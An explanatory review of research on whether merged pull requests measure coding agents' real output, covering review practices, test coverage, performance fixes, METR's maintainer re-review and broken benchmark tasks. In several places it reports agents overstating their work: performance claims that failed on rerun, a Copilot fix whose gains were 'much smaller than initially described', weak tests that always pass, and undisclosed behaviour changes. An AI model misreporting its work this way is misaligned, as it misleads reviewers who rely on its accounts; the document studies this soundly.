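Most of the submitter's apparent importance comes from whether the account that opened the pull request also made the merge decision. When it did, the odds of a merge (the chance of a merge divided by the chance of no merge) were 219 times as high for human pull requests and 5,419 times as high for agent ones. This is nearly circular, because people who merge their own work have already decided to accept it. The unmerged group also includes pull requests that are still open, which nobody has decided on yet. The result is better evidence of how common self-merging is than of how reviewers treat strangers. Submitters merged 78% of the accepted agent pull requests themselves, compared with 58% of the human ones.

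*Merged, Not Measured* gives better evidence on how standing affects acceptance, because it uses only what was known when a pull request opened. It covers 1,105 closed pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Repositories that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Acceptance also rose with an agent's own record in the repository, from 37% for agents new to the project to 70% for those with at least 20 earlier merges there. Some of this pattern comes from developers who routinely merge whatever their own agent produces, so not all of it reflects trust the agent has earned.

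Two pull requests in the open-source project crewAI come close to a natural experiment. Devin opened the first, which deleted two lines of code that duplicated results in the prompts sent to a language model. An automated review appeared under a maintainer's account, nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it eight days later. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

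#### Who can merge without approval

The same study compared 1,059 agent pull requests, nearly all by Devin, with 953 human ones in five repositories. Developers merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the humans'. When someone other than the author had approved a pull request, the merge rate was about 95% in both groups. Agents' pull requests got this approval less often, in 35% of cases compared with 53% for humans'. The difference was larger among pull requests without approval, where 61% of the human ones were merged, usually by their authors, compared with 12% of the agents'.

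If only merges by someone other than the author count, the rates are 39% for agents and 35% for people. A company that compares its agents' merge rate with its engineers' could therefore find a large gap that comes mostly from who has permission to merge. The gap could also reverse if agents work under their users' accounts, because the users can merge the agents' work themselves.

### Size, comments and content

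Smaller changes are merged somewhat more often. The median merged performance fix in *Merged, Not Measured* changed 90 lines, and the median rejected one changed 159. But among the three main agents, only Copilot's merged and rejected fixes differed clearly in size. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) likewise found that size is more closely tied to review effort than to whether a change is accepted.

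Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of a merge for human pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agent ones. Perhaps comments to a person more often start a conversation that improves the change, while comments on agent work more often list faults that nobody fixes. The data can't confirm this explanation, and difficult changes probably attract more comments whoever wrote them.

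In *Merged, Not Measured*, the share of changed lines that were deletions was 0.26 in merged fixes and 0.15 in rejected ones. This difference held within each of the three main agents and within repositories, and it is the paper's strongest sign that the code itself affects whether a fix is merged. Fixes that replace slow code seem to be merged more often than fixes that add a mechanism beside it, such as another cache for the maintainers to look after.

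In a blind comparison, a Claude Opus model reviewed 40 pairs of fixes, one merged and one rejected, each pair by the same agent in the same repository. Asked which it would merge, the model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because the other added more complexity. The model may have seen some of these public decisions in training, and some merged fixes had probably improved during review. Still, the result suggests that maintainers' decisions reflect real differences in the code, which gives some support for using merges as a measure.

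### Merges without review and time to merge

In the sample of *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the roughly 14% for human pull requests by early 2026. But the developer who had started the agent was the only person who examined the change in 40.1% of agent pull requests. The corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

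Agent pull requests get more independent review than human ones if the developer who directed the agent and checked its code counts as a reviewer, since that developer gives a second opinion on code a machine wrote. They get less if the developer counts as the author, who is only checking their own work. The better classification probably depends on how closely the developer directed the agent. A developer who specified every step will tend to miss the same problems as the agent, while one who wrote a one-line request may judge the result more independently.

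Agent pull requests that get merged are usually merged quickly. Among performance changes up to June 2026, Peng and colleagues found a median of 5.0 hours from opening to merging for agents and 19.2 hours for people. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* reports a longer median for agents than for people. Differences between agents could explain the conflict. In the first version of AIDev, the median was 0.3 hours for Codex, 3.9 for people and 17.2 for Copilot, so the overall median for agents depends on how much of the sample comes from each agent.

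A very fast merge often means nobody discussed the change. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that developers merged 306 of their own agents' performance fixes, 209 of them within an hour, and that 97% of those fast merges had no written human comment. One was a Codex fix to wavesurfer.js, a program for displaying audio. The fix was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming wouldn't require recalculating it. The owner merged it after four minutes, but the new code never saved a value it needed to check the stored data, so the program kept recalculating everything.

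### What reviewers ask of performance changes

Performance changes are a good way to see how much evidence reviewers demand. An ordinary test can show that a program still gives the right answer, but not that it runs faster. To show that, someone has to time the old and new versions, preferably several times and on realistic data.

Peng and colleagues compared 1,130 agent pull requests meant to improve performance with 1,130 human ones from the same weeks. Developers merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the humans'. The amount of evidence can't explain this 19-point gap, because it was similar in both groups. About four fifths of each group included some justification for the claimed improvement, but only about half of those included a measurement, such as a time or an amount of memory, which is roughly 42% of each group.

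At first, agents that justified their pull requests relied more often than people did on reasoning from the code, and less often on benchmarks, which are timed runs. In the second quarter of 2025, benchmarks were the main evidence in 32% of justified agent pull requests and 49% of human ones. A year later, the shares were 60% for agents and 59% for people. Agents may have become better at measuring, or only better at writing descriptions that look as if somebody had measured. Peng and colleagues accepted the reported numbers without rerunning the benchmarks.

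*Merged, Not Measured* found that human reviewers asked for a measurement in only 13 of 480 rejected fixes, and that 61% of rejections had no stated reason. Fixes that came with a measurement were no more likely to be merged than the rest once the study accounted for differences between agents. Developers also merged fixes that changed a test no more often than those that didn't (55% and 58%).

One of the 13 requests shows that asking can be useful. Copilot had proposed storing some frequently used values in a graphics add-on for the game Skyrim. A reviewer asked what this would save in practice, and Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". The pull request was closed within four hours.

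#### Whether merged fixes made the software faster

The study also reran 30 merged fixes, timing the old and new code at three workload sizes. A fix passed if it made the program at least 5% faster, by a statistically significant margin, and was consistent with any number its description claimed. Eighteen passed. Three were faster but fell short of their claims, and nine gave no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did in ways their descriptions didn't mention. For example, one change to a permission system could deny users access they should have had.

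The 30 fixes are not a random sample, because they had to be easy to build and run in isolation. That requirement favoured small changes whose gains can disappear in a larger program, so their failure rate may overstate the rate for merged fixes in general. In a separate rerun of 23 rejected fixes, six claims held up, four held up partly and 13 failed. This is not good evidence that maintainers picked the better fixes, because the rejected ones faced a different test and had all been chosen for coming with a claim of measured improvement.

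All 30 merged fixes changed at least one test file, but those tests usually didn't show whether the fix worked. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests would run on the old code, they passed there too. Copilot added a typical test of this kind to rsbuild, a website build tool, in another of the study's fixes. The test required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds, but the old version took only about 0.04, so the function could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

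The tests ran every performance-relevant changed line in ten of the 30 merged fixes, but eight of those ten still failed to deliver the improvement. These were mostly changes of one to five lines, which are easy to cover and rarely save much time, so full coverage didn't cause the failures. But a project that required full coverage of new code would have accepted all eight. Only two of the 30 fixes came with a test that failed on the old code because that code was too slow.

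## How much merged agent code is covered by tests

A passing test run is evidence about a change only if the tests run the new code. Most public projects don't record whether their tests do this, so researchers have to find out afterwards. They can look for test files among the changed files, which is easy to do for thousands of pull requests. They can also rebuild each old version of a project, run its tests and record which lines the tests reach, but this is much slower and works only for projects that still build.

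### Pull requests that change test files

In *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) looked for test files in AIDev's curated subset of agent pull requests from popular repositories. They counted a pull request as containing tests if it added or modified at least one test file. The share with tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July.

Codex accounts for much of the rise. All of January's pull requests came from Devin, whose share stayed around a third for most of the period. Codex entered the data in May with a share of 31% and reached 58% in July, when it wrote more than two thirds of the pull requests. Between May and July, Copilot's share rose from 35% to 44% and Claude Code's from 43% to 55%, although Claude Code had only 23 pull requests in May. Cursor was still at 23% in July.

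Haque and colleagues identified test files mainly by looking for words such as "test" or "spec" in file and folder names. This doesn't show whether a test runs the new code or checks its result. If an agent adds the shop's discount function and corrects a typo in a login page test in the same pull request, the pull request counts as containing tests, although no test runs the new function. A pull request that changes only one line of the checkout counts as having no tests, even if dozens of existing tests already run that line.

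Documentation changes rarely need tests, so the share of pull requests that touch a test file doesn't need to reach 100%. Depending on the agent, 1% to 13% of documentation changes touched a test file, compared with 30% to 58% of new features. A rise in the overall share can therefore mean that agents test more or that people give them more work that needs testing.

Agents' first tests often needed further work. When all of a pull request's test files came with the first submission, later commits revised at least one of them in 59% of Devin's pull requests, 45% of Copilot's and only 4% of Codex's. Haque and colleagues couldn't tell whether a person or the agent made these edits. Codex's low figure may mean that its tests were good, or that developers merged them too quickly to find problems, since the median Codex pull request with tests closed within about a minute.

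### Running the tests with and without the agent's own

In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured coverage by running the tests. They started with 4,882 agent pull requests from AIDev, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of the 4,387 that changed code outside the tests, 49.6% also changed tests. They measured coverage only for merged pull requests from repositories with at least ten agent pull requests, and more than a third of those repositories failed to build. That left 213 pull requests from 10 Java repositories and 1,664 from 34 Python repositories.

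For each pull request, Dipongkor and colleagues took the project as it stood with the agent's change, ran the whole test suite, and recorded which of the added lines ran. If the agent had also changed tests, they undid only those test changes and ran the suite again. The rest of the code is identical in both runs, so any difference in coverage comes from the agent's tests:

gain from the agent's tests = diff coverage with them − diff coverage without them

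Suppose the shop already has a checkout test that buys an article at 25% off. If the agent adds a test with a discount of 150%, diff coverage of the discount function rises from 67% to 100%.

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests measured | 213 | 1,664 |
| Added lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Same figure for the median pull request | 71.1% | 0% |
| Pull requests that also changed tests | 64 | 605 |
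| Their diff coverage without the agent's tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Their diff coverage with the agent's tests | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Share in which the agent's tests raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |

In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the added lines. Even if a required check passed on all of these pull requests, it would have shown at most that the changes hadn't broken anything else.

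The figures of 61.5% for Java and 27.0% for Python exclude the agents' own tests. By rough arithmetic, including them raises coverage to 66–72% in Java and 30–35% in Python, depending on whether the average weights pull requests or lines equally. The agents' tests helped most with new features, where existing tests could reach little of the code. They raised coverage of new features in Java from 39.7% to 87.0%, but in only 17 pull requests. In Python, they raised it from 18.3% to 31.3% across 364 pull requests.

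#### Tests that didn't raise coverage

The 35.9% for Java is low partly because about 42% of the Java pull requests with test changes already had full coverage from existing tests, so new tests couldn't have raised it. Where coverage could improve, the agents' tests raised it in about half of cases or more. New tests can also be useful without reaching new lines, because they may try different inputs or add assertions that the old tests lacked.

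Existing coverage is a weaker excuse for the Python result. Only 8% of the Python pull requests without a gain already had full coverage, and about three quarters added tests that didn't run the agent's new lines.

Some of the low coverage may be due to how the study measured it. When Python loads a file, it normally runs the top-level imports and function definitions, even if no test calls the functions. The tests missed 58.4% of added import lines and 54.1% of added definitions, which suggests that they never loaded many of the changed files. Some of these files are probably scripts or examples that nobody tests. Others may have tests that need a database, a paid service or some other setup that the researchers' machines lacked. In those cases, coverage in the project's own CI would be higher than the study found.

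The Java figures are weak evidence about large projects because the ten repositories that built successfully are small, with a median of 29,000 lines of code compared with 102,000 for all the Java projects.

#### Error handling

Tests were least likely to run error-handling code. They did not run 86.0% of added lines in Java's "try" and "catch" blocks, which contain code that may fail and the response if it does, or 81.0% of the equivalent lines in Python. They also did not run 67.5% of Java lines and 82.3% of Python lines that report an error to the rest of the program. The 86.0% figure comes from only 43 lines, but the Python figures come from 1,356 and 536 lines, respectively.

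These lines are harder to reach because a test has to make something go wrong. Testing an ordinary purchase in the shop's checkout is easy, but to test what happens when the card company's server doesn't respond, the developer or agent has to simulate the failure. Without that test, the checkout might charge a customer twice the first time the real server fails. A merge count would still include the checkout as one finished change, and a demonstration wouldn't reveal any such bug if the server was working at the time.

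#### Why developers merged untested changes more often

Developers in the study merged 1,692 of the 2,211 agent pull requests that changed code without changing tests (77%), and 1,346 of the 2,176 that changed both (62%). So 56% of the merged agent pull requests that changed code included no test changes.

Developers probably rejected changes with tests because those changes were bigger and more ambitious, not because of the tests themselves. When an agent changed only tests, developers merged 430 of 495 pull requests, or 87%. In Haque and colleagues' data, the median Claude Code pull request changed 1,736 lines if it contained tests and 183 if it didn't. For Codex, the medians were 133 and 39. A larger change takes longer to read and gives a reviewer more to object to.

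Task type probably matters as well. Over a third of the Java pull requests without tests touched some code but were mainly about documentation, and Pinna and colleagues found that developers merge documentation far more readily than new features. The comparison also counts open pull requests as unmerged, and large ones may stay open longer.

Haque and colleagues compared merge rates separately for each agent, using only closed pull requests, and most of the gap disappeared. Developers merged 85.2% of Codex's pull requests with tests and 86.2% of those without. For Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor, the two rates were within four points of each other, in either direction. Devin was the exception, at 44.1% with tests and 60.6% without. These figures don't adjust for size or task either, but they are little evidence that including tests helps an agent's change get merged. Anyone counting merges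 shouldn't assume that merging filters out untested code.

### Agents and people in the same projects

Dipongkor and colleagues measured no human pull requests, so their results can't show whether people would have left less code untested. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests from people and agents, using 114,134 that developers merged between January 2025 and April 2026. These came from 391 Java repositories, each with at least ten pull requests from people and ten with a visible trace of an agent. Milanese and colleagues call the 18,375 pull requests with a trace agent-supported, because a person may have written part of the change. Some of the other 95,759 may contain AI work that left no trace.

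Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests of the same size within the same repository and found that the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high for agent-supported pull requests as for human ones. For changes of 50 lines in a typical repository, 56.4% of agent-supported pull requests change tests, compared with 43.8% of human ones. With all the repositories pooled, the shares are almost the same, at 60.1% and 59.4%.

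This is a form of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because people use agents more in projects that test less. Here is a made-up example with two projects:

| | Human pull requests with tests | Agent pull requests with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Project that tests a lot | 56 of 80 (70%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Project that tests little | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Both projects pooled | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

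Half of the agents' work is in the project that tests little, compared with a fifth of people's work. This difference is just large enough to hide the agents' lead in each project when the two projects are combined.

Agent-supported pull requests changed tests more often in 272 of the 391 repositories and less often in 114. The difference was smallest in repositories where testing was already standard practice or was rare for everyone, and largest in those in between.

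Among pull requests that change tests, those involving an agent are about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add a new test and 5 to 8 points less likely to modify an existing one. Writing a new test requires understanding only the change at hand, while updating an old one requires working out what someone else meant it to check. If this pattern continues, projects may accumulate outdated tests that still pass but no longer check anything useful.

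#### Coverage of new code

Milanese and colleagues compared coverage by building each project and running its tests before and after every pull request. This worked for 3,619 pull requests from 95 repositories. In a typical repository, tests ran 51.3% of the new production lines (code outside the tests) in agent-supported pull requests and 48.1% in human ones. The 95% confidence interval for this 3.2-point difference is −2.6 to +8.9 points, so coverage may be slightly lower for agents than for people, about the same or noticeably higher.

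In both groups, the pull request's own tests ran about three quarters of the new lines that any test covered. That looks very different from Dipongkor and colleagues' results for Python, where agents' own tests usually added no coverage. Part of the gap arises because Milanese and colleagues count a line if the new tests run it, even if old tests do too, whereas Dipongkor and colleagues count only lines that no other test reached.

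The main limitation of this coverage comparison is that it includes only pull requests that changed tests. Those that changed only production code are the most likely to have poor coverage. Agents leave tests out less often than people in the same project, so including these pull requests might favour agents. The effect is unclear, though, because some of them may need no new tests, while others may contain code that no test runs.

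In pull requests that changed only tests, agents' tests covered less code than people's. They ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes (units of Java code) they touched, compared with 55.6% for people's tests. Only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups, so the difference needs confirming. It also applies only to extra testing work, not to how well tests cover newly merged features.

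### Whether agents or projects are at fault

According to Milanese and colleagues, *Test Coverage of Code Changes in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Alves and Teixeira, 2026) found higher diff coverage in Python pull requests written only by AI than in human ones, and broadly similar assertion quality. Alves and Teixeira chose the human pull requests from the same repositories as the AI ones but then pooled them, so differences between projects could still have affected the result. Even so, the result makes it less likely that the 27.0% for Python reflects something only agents do.

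In *Testing with AI Agents*, Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) studied 2,232 commits that added tests in ten TypeScript projects. AI wrote 16.4% of them. The median AI test had two assertions, compared with one for the median human test. Yoshimoto and colleagues conclude that AI tests improve coverage about as much as human ones, but could measure this in only three projects, which had 59 AI commits in total.

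The changes in coverage were also tiny. In a project called liam, the average AI commit raised coverage of the whole project by 0.07 percentage points, while the average human commit lowered it by 0.09. In another project, helper, neither kind of commit changed the share of statements that tests ran, and human commits did more to test both outcomes of each condition. These figures measure project coverage, not diff coverage, so they can't show whether tests ran the new lines.

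The evidence on the quality of assertions conflicts. In Milanese and colleagues' data, 6.4% of the tests that agents added had no explicit check that could fail, compared with 10.6% of people's tests. But *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), which classified 179,732 AI test files and 24,941 human ones from AIDev, found that 11.58% of AI assertions were ambiguous or of no recognised type, compared with 1.46% of human ones. It also found that agents tested a wider variety of unusual inputs. The AIDev comparison pools projects and programming languages, and an assertion may be unrecognised only because the classifier doesn't cover its style. Milanese and colleagues don't count checks that a test delegates to a helper function, and people delegate checks this way somewhat more often than agents do. Neither result shows whether agents' or people's tests would catch more faults.

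Poor test coverage of new code also predates coding agents. Milanese and colleagues cite a study by Bailey and Cadar (2025), which found that overall coverage rose in nine mature projects over a decade while many individual changes remained poorly tested. In *Change And Cover*, Zhou (2026) observes that changed lines can go untested even in projects with extensive test suites. Zhou's tool uses a language model to write tests for those lines, and reviewers rated the tests 4.53 out of 5 for being worth adding. Some of the missing coverage therefore seems easy to add on request.

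A project's existing tests and merge requirements probably affect coverage more than whether an agent or a person wrote the change. In the best comparison, which looks within projects, agents change tests more often than people do, and about half of new production lines are untested whoever wrote them. The evidence is stronger for Java than for Python, where the very low figures come from a study without a human comparison.

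Agents can still make the problem worse even if they test as much as people do. In Milanese and colleagues' data, the median agent-supported pull request changed 93 lines of Java and the median human one changed 52, so the same percentage of untested code means more untested lines. People who write a function by hand also have to think about each line at least once, but if they merge an agent's function after a glance, tests may be the only thing that could have caught a mistake.

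### What coverage can and can't predict

All these comparisons assume that coverage is worth having, which is disputed. The best-known challenge is *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), by Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes. They built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs by drawing random sets of tests from each program's own suite, then measured each new suite's coverage and the share of planted faults it caught.

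Inozemtseva and Holmes found that test suites with higher coverage caught more faults, but tended to contain more tests. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but is a poor way to judge a test suite.

One objection to holding the number of tests constant is that it removes much of the purpose of coverage. Developers usually add a test when they see an untested line, so the suite grows as its coverage rises. Comparing suites of equal size doesn't measure the value of those added tests, though it does show that if two suites have 500 tests each, the one with higher coverage isn't necessarily much better.

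Planted faults are an imperfect standard too. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, 2026) cites work by Papadakis and colleagues that compared test suites of equal size and found that the share of planted faults a suite caught was also only weakly correlated with finding real faults. Still, the suites that caught the largest shares tended to find more real faults. Leith also cites research in which the number and quality of assertions predicted how effective tests were, while coverage didn't.

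For a single merge, the logic is simpler than for a whole suite. A test can't fail because of a fault in a line that never runs, at least not directly, so

share of faults caught = share of faults in covered lines × share of those that the tests catch

If faults are spread evenly over the new lines, tests that run 27% of those lines can catch at most 27% of the faults. Tests that run every new line may catch all of the faults, some of them, or none, as the shop's test without assertions showed. Low diff coverage is therefore good evidence that tests haven't checked a change, but high coverage is only weak evidence that they have.

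#### How many faults tests catch in the lines they run

Leith's own experiment gives some idea of the second factor in that formula. It compares tests from Extractor, a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch over several weeks, with tests from Django and Pandas, two large Python projects whose tests were written mainly by people. In 78% of the episodes in which Claude wrote or edited Extractor's tests, nobody had asked it to.

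For each test, Leith reverted the code change that came with it and checked whether the test then failed. In separate experiments, Leith added small faults, first in the lines the change had modified and then anywhere in the relevant code that the test appeared to run.

| | Extractor (AI) | Django (human) | Pandas (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that failed when Leith undid the original change | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
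| Planted faults caught in the changed lines | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Planted faults caught anywhere in the code the test ran | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |

Claude's tests did about as well as the human-written tests on all three measures. The comparison covers only one tool written by one model, but that model is much newer than the agents in AIDev, and Leith points out that coding models improved a great deal in late 2025. Agents' tests may therefore be better today than those Dipongkor and colleagues measured.

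The first row is so high partly because somebody wrote each test with that change in mind. The planted faults are more like the mistakes a later change might introduce, and about half of them went unnoticed even though the test ran the faulty code. When a test missed an undone change, it was usually because an assertion was too loose to distinguish the old behaviour from the new. Some planted faults are harmless, as in the shop example, and another test in the same suite may catch what one test misses. Whole suites caught 58.8% of planted faults for Extractor and 58.3% for a part of Django of similar size. The totals include faults in lines that no test ran.

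### A model of escaped faults

Low coverage can increase the merge count, because a fault that tests miss often leads to another merge when somebody fixes it. The following model shows how large the effect could be. Its numbers are illustrative, except for the 27%, which is Dipongkor and colleagues' figure for Python.

A company's developers used to merge 60 changes a month, and tests ran 80% of the new lines. With agents they merge 100, and tests run 27%. In both periods, one change in five contains a fault, and tests catch 70% of the faults in lines they run. Developers repair those faults before merging, with no extra work. The remaining faults escape into the merged code. Finding and repairing an escaped fault takes as much work as two ordinary changes, and the repair adds one merged pull request, called a follow-up fix. Follow-up fixes contain no faults.

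escaped faults = changes × 0.2 × (1 − coverage × 0.7)

counted merges = changes + escaped faults

net useful output = changes − 2 × escaped faults

| Per month | Before | With agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 60 | 100 | +67% |
| Faulty changes | 12 | 20 | +67% |
| Faults that tests catch | 6.7 | 3.8 | −44% |
| Escaped faults | 5.3 | 16.2 | +207% |
| Counted merges | 65.3 | 116.2 | +78% |
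| Net useful output | 49.4 | 67.6 | +37% |

The company would report a 78% increase in merged pull requests, about twice the true gain of 37%. Each extra escaped fault widens the gap because it adds a merge to the count and subtracts two changes' worth of work from output.

The gap comes entirely from the fall in coverage. Counted merges and net output would both have risen by 67% if coverage had stayed at 80%, or if it had been 27% all along. A merge count can therefore be a fair way to compare a team with its own past, even when the team tests very little, provided that coverage, the fault rate and the work each repair takes haven't changed.

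A fall from 80% to 27% is a severe case. Milanese and colleagues found no such difference between agents and people in the same projects, so a company that uses agents on its existing, well-tested code shouldn't expect such a fall. It is more plausible when agents let people start many new programs that have no tests yet, or when a company merges so much more code that people stop insisting on tests.

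The 70% catch rate may be too high, since individual tests in Leith's experiment caught only about half of the planted faults. Lowering it to 50% slightly narrows the gap between the model's two results, with counted merges up 75% and net output up 43%. The gap narrows because losing coverage does less harm when tests catch fewer of the faults in the lines they run.

The cost of an escaped fault matters far more. A wrong label on a button might take a few minutes to correct, while a fault that corrupts customers' orders could occupy a team for weeks. Changing only this cost gives:

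| Cost of an escaped fault, in ordinary changes | Net output before | Net output with agents | Change in net output | Change in counted merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7 | 83.8 | +53% | +78% |
| 2 | 49.4 | 67.6 | +37% | +78% |
| 3 | 44.2 | 51.3 | +16% | +78% |
| 4 | 38.9 | 35.1 | −10% | +78% |

If an average escaped fault cancels out the work of more than about 3.7 ordinary changes, the company gets less useful work done with the agents than it did before them, even though its merge count is still up by 78%.

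## Expert re-review and the later history of accepted changes

The model of escaped faults depends on how many faults get past the tests, which a merge count doesn't measure. To look for evidence, some researchers asked experienced developers to re-review changes that had passed the tests. Others followed accepted changes for weeks or months to see whether anybody repaired, removed or rewrote them.

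### Maintainers review changes that passed the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A program grades each solution by running tests that the AI model can't see. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers of these projects did the grading instead. Two were from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the problems. The changes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

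The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change or ask for revisions, and gave their main reason. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. It didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change.

On re-review, experts accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that had already been merged. Some of the rejections were probably due to the artificial setting, since the problems were old and a project's standards can change. But if about a third of past merges fail a second review, a single merge is a noisy judgement of the code, whether a human or an agent wrote it.

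METR didn't want to blame the models for this noise, so it divided their results by the human rate:

corrected merge rate = share the maintainers would merge ÷ 0.68

If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its corrected rate is 50%. The corrected rate for the human changes is 100% by definition. Test scores need no correction, because every human change passes the tests.

Averaged over the five models, test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than the raw merge rates and 24.2 points higher than the corrected ones. Together, the two gaps imply roughly these averages:

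| Measure | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| The model's change passed the tests | 58% |
| Maintainers would merge it | 23% |
| The same, corrected for the human baseline | 33% |

METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after the correction.

The gap is less certain than METR's margin of error suggests, because that margin leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% human rate, which is based on only 47 changes. The true human rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some human changes, since these were already in their projects. That would have raised the human rate and made the models look worse by comparison. The gap was also much larger for pytest (43 points) than for Sphinx (23) or scikit-learn (18). Pytest had only one reviewer,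 so it's impossible to tell whether its larger gap reflects the project's standards or the reviewer's.

#### Why they refused

The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups. Some changes were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't properly solve the problem. The last two are functional faults that the tests had missed.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults among its passing changes. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.

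Test results might still be a fair guide to useful work if the remaining objections were mostly about style, so METR also had maintainers rate how close each change was to being mergeable. The human changes averaged 90%. Even when METR counted every change rated above 80% as a success, the models' corrected scores were only about half their test scores, so minor objections alone don't explain the gap.

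Expert review can also change how agents compare with each other. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), an active maintainer of LLVM, a widely used set of components for building compilers, reviewed every AI repair that had passed the tests. An agent designed for LLVM produced 22% more passing repairs than a general-purpose one, and 38% more repairs that the maintainer judged valid. Some of the invalid repairs changed the right part of the code, but incorrectly. Only one expert reviewed the repairs, because experienced LLVM reviewers have little time.

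These results partly support merge counts, because a merge by a careful maintainer is better evidence than a passed test. But that support is weak when developers merge their own agents' work within half an hour, as most did in Hua's closer sample.

#### What the study leaves out

Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after a reviewer objects. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of producing mergeable work. Many of the rejected changes might have needed only one more round of revision.

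The maintainers also had no CI results, although METR told them the changes had passed tests. Other conditions favoured the models, since METR asked maintainers to ignore missing tests and removed leftover debugging files from the changes by hand. The tasks were small too, with human solutions averaging about 17 changed lines, so the study doesn't show how maintainers would judge an agent's thousand-line feature.

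The biggest limit of the evidence today is the age of the models studied. Anthropic alone has released several generations since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no comparable study of newer models seems to exist. The forum post *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues from METR's data that models made no progress in programming for over a year, but concedes that nobody has measured merge rates as carefully for later models. The apparent lack of progress may come from the choice of models, which weren't all their makers' flagships. METR found only weak evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only the leading model of each period.

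### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also fail a change that works. METR's maintainers looked at 31 changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the benchmark's tests, and found a valid change for only one of those problems. METR hadn't picked these changes at random, so the true rate could be higher.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports far more problems in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark on which Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0%. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated the flagged tasks and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and their judgements put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The true share could be higher, because both reviews covered only flagged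 tasks.

Suppose the task is to write a function that applies a discount, and a hidden test calls the function "discounted". A correct function named "apply_discount" would fail, even though the instructions didn't specify a name. OpenAI found many tests that required unstated details like this. It also found instructions that omitted requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

Other tests were too weak and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers found this problem in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the 4.1% that the agents found. The best models now pass 80.3% of the benchmark, so if 30% of it is broken, they must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

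The audit also affects how to interpret Hua's finding that newer models barely changed merge rates or failed checks. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by about 11 points on SWE-Bench Pro, but so many of the benchmark's tasks were broken that this lead may be a poor guide to how much better Fable 5 was at ordinary work.

Weak tests matter more than strict ones for merge counts. OpenAI points out that developers wrote many of these tests to check one specific solution, which is unfair to a model that must find its own solution without seeing them. In an ordinary project, the developer can see that a test expects a different name and change either the function or the test. A wrongly rejected change therefore takes some time to fix and may delay a merge, while a wrongly accepted one puts a fault in the main branch and adds to the count.

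### Warnings in merged bug fixes

Merged changes can sometimes be checked without an expert. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran SonarQube on Python projects before and after 1,210 bug fixes by agents were merged, and counted any warning that appeared only afterwards as new. They conclude that a merge doesn't reliably reflect the quality of the code.

Across all five agents in Cynthia and colleagues' data, 1,020 of the 1,210 fixes (84%) introduced no new warnings. The other 190 introduced 1,190 warnings, including 233 from a single pull request. About 89% of the warnings concerned code that may be hard to maintain, such as repeated text or overly complicated functions. Larger changes produced more warnings, and once the researchers adjusted for size, the differences between agents were not statistically significant.

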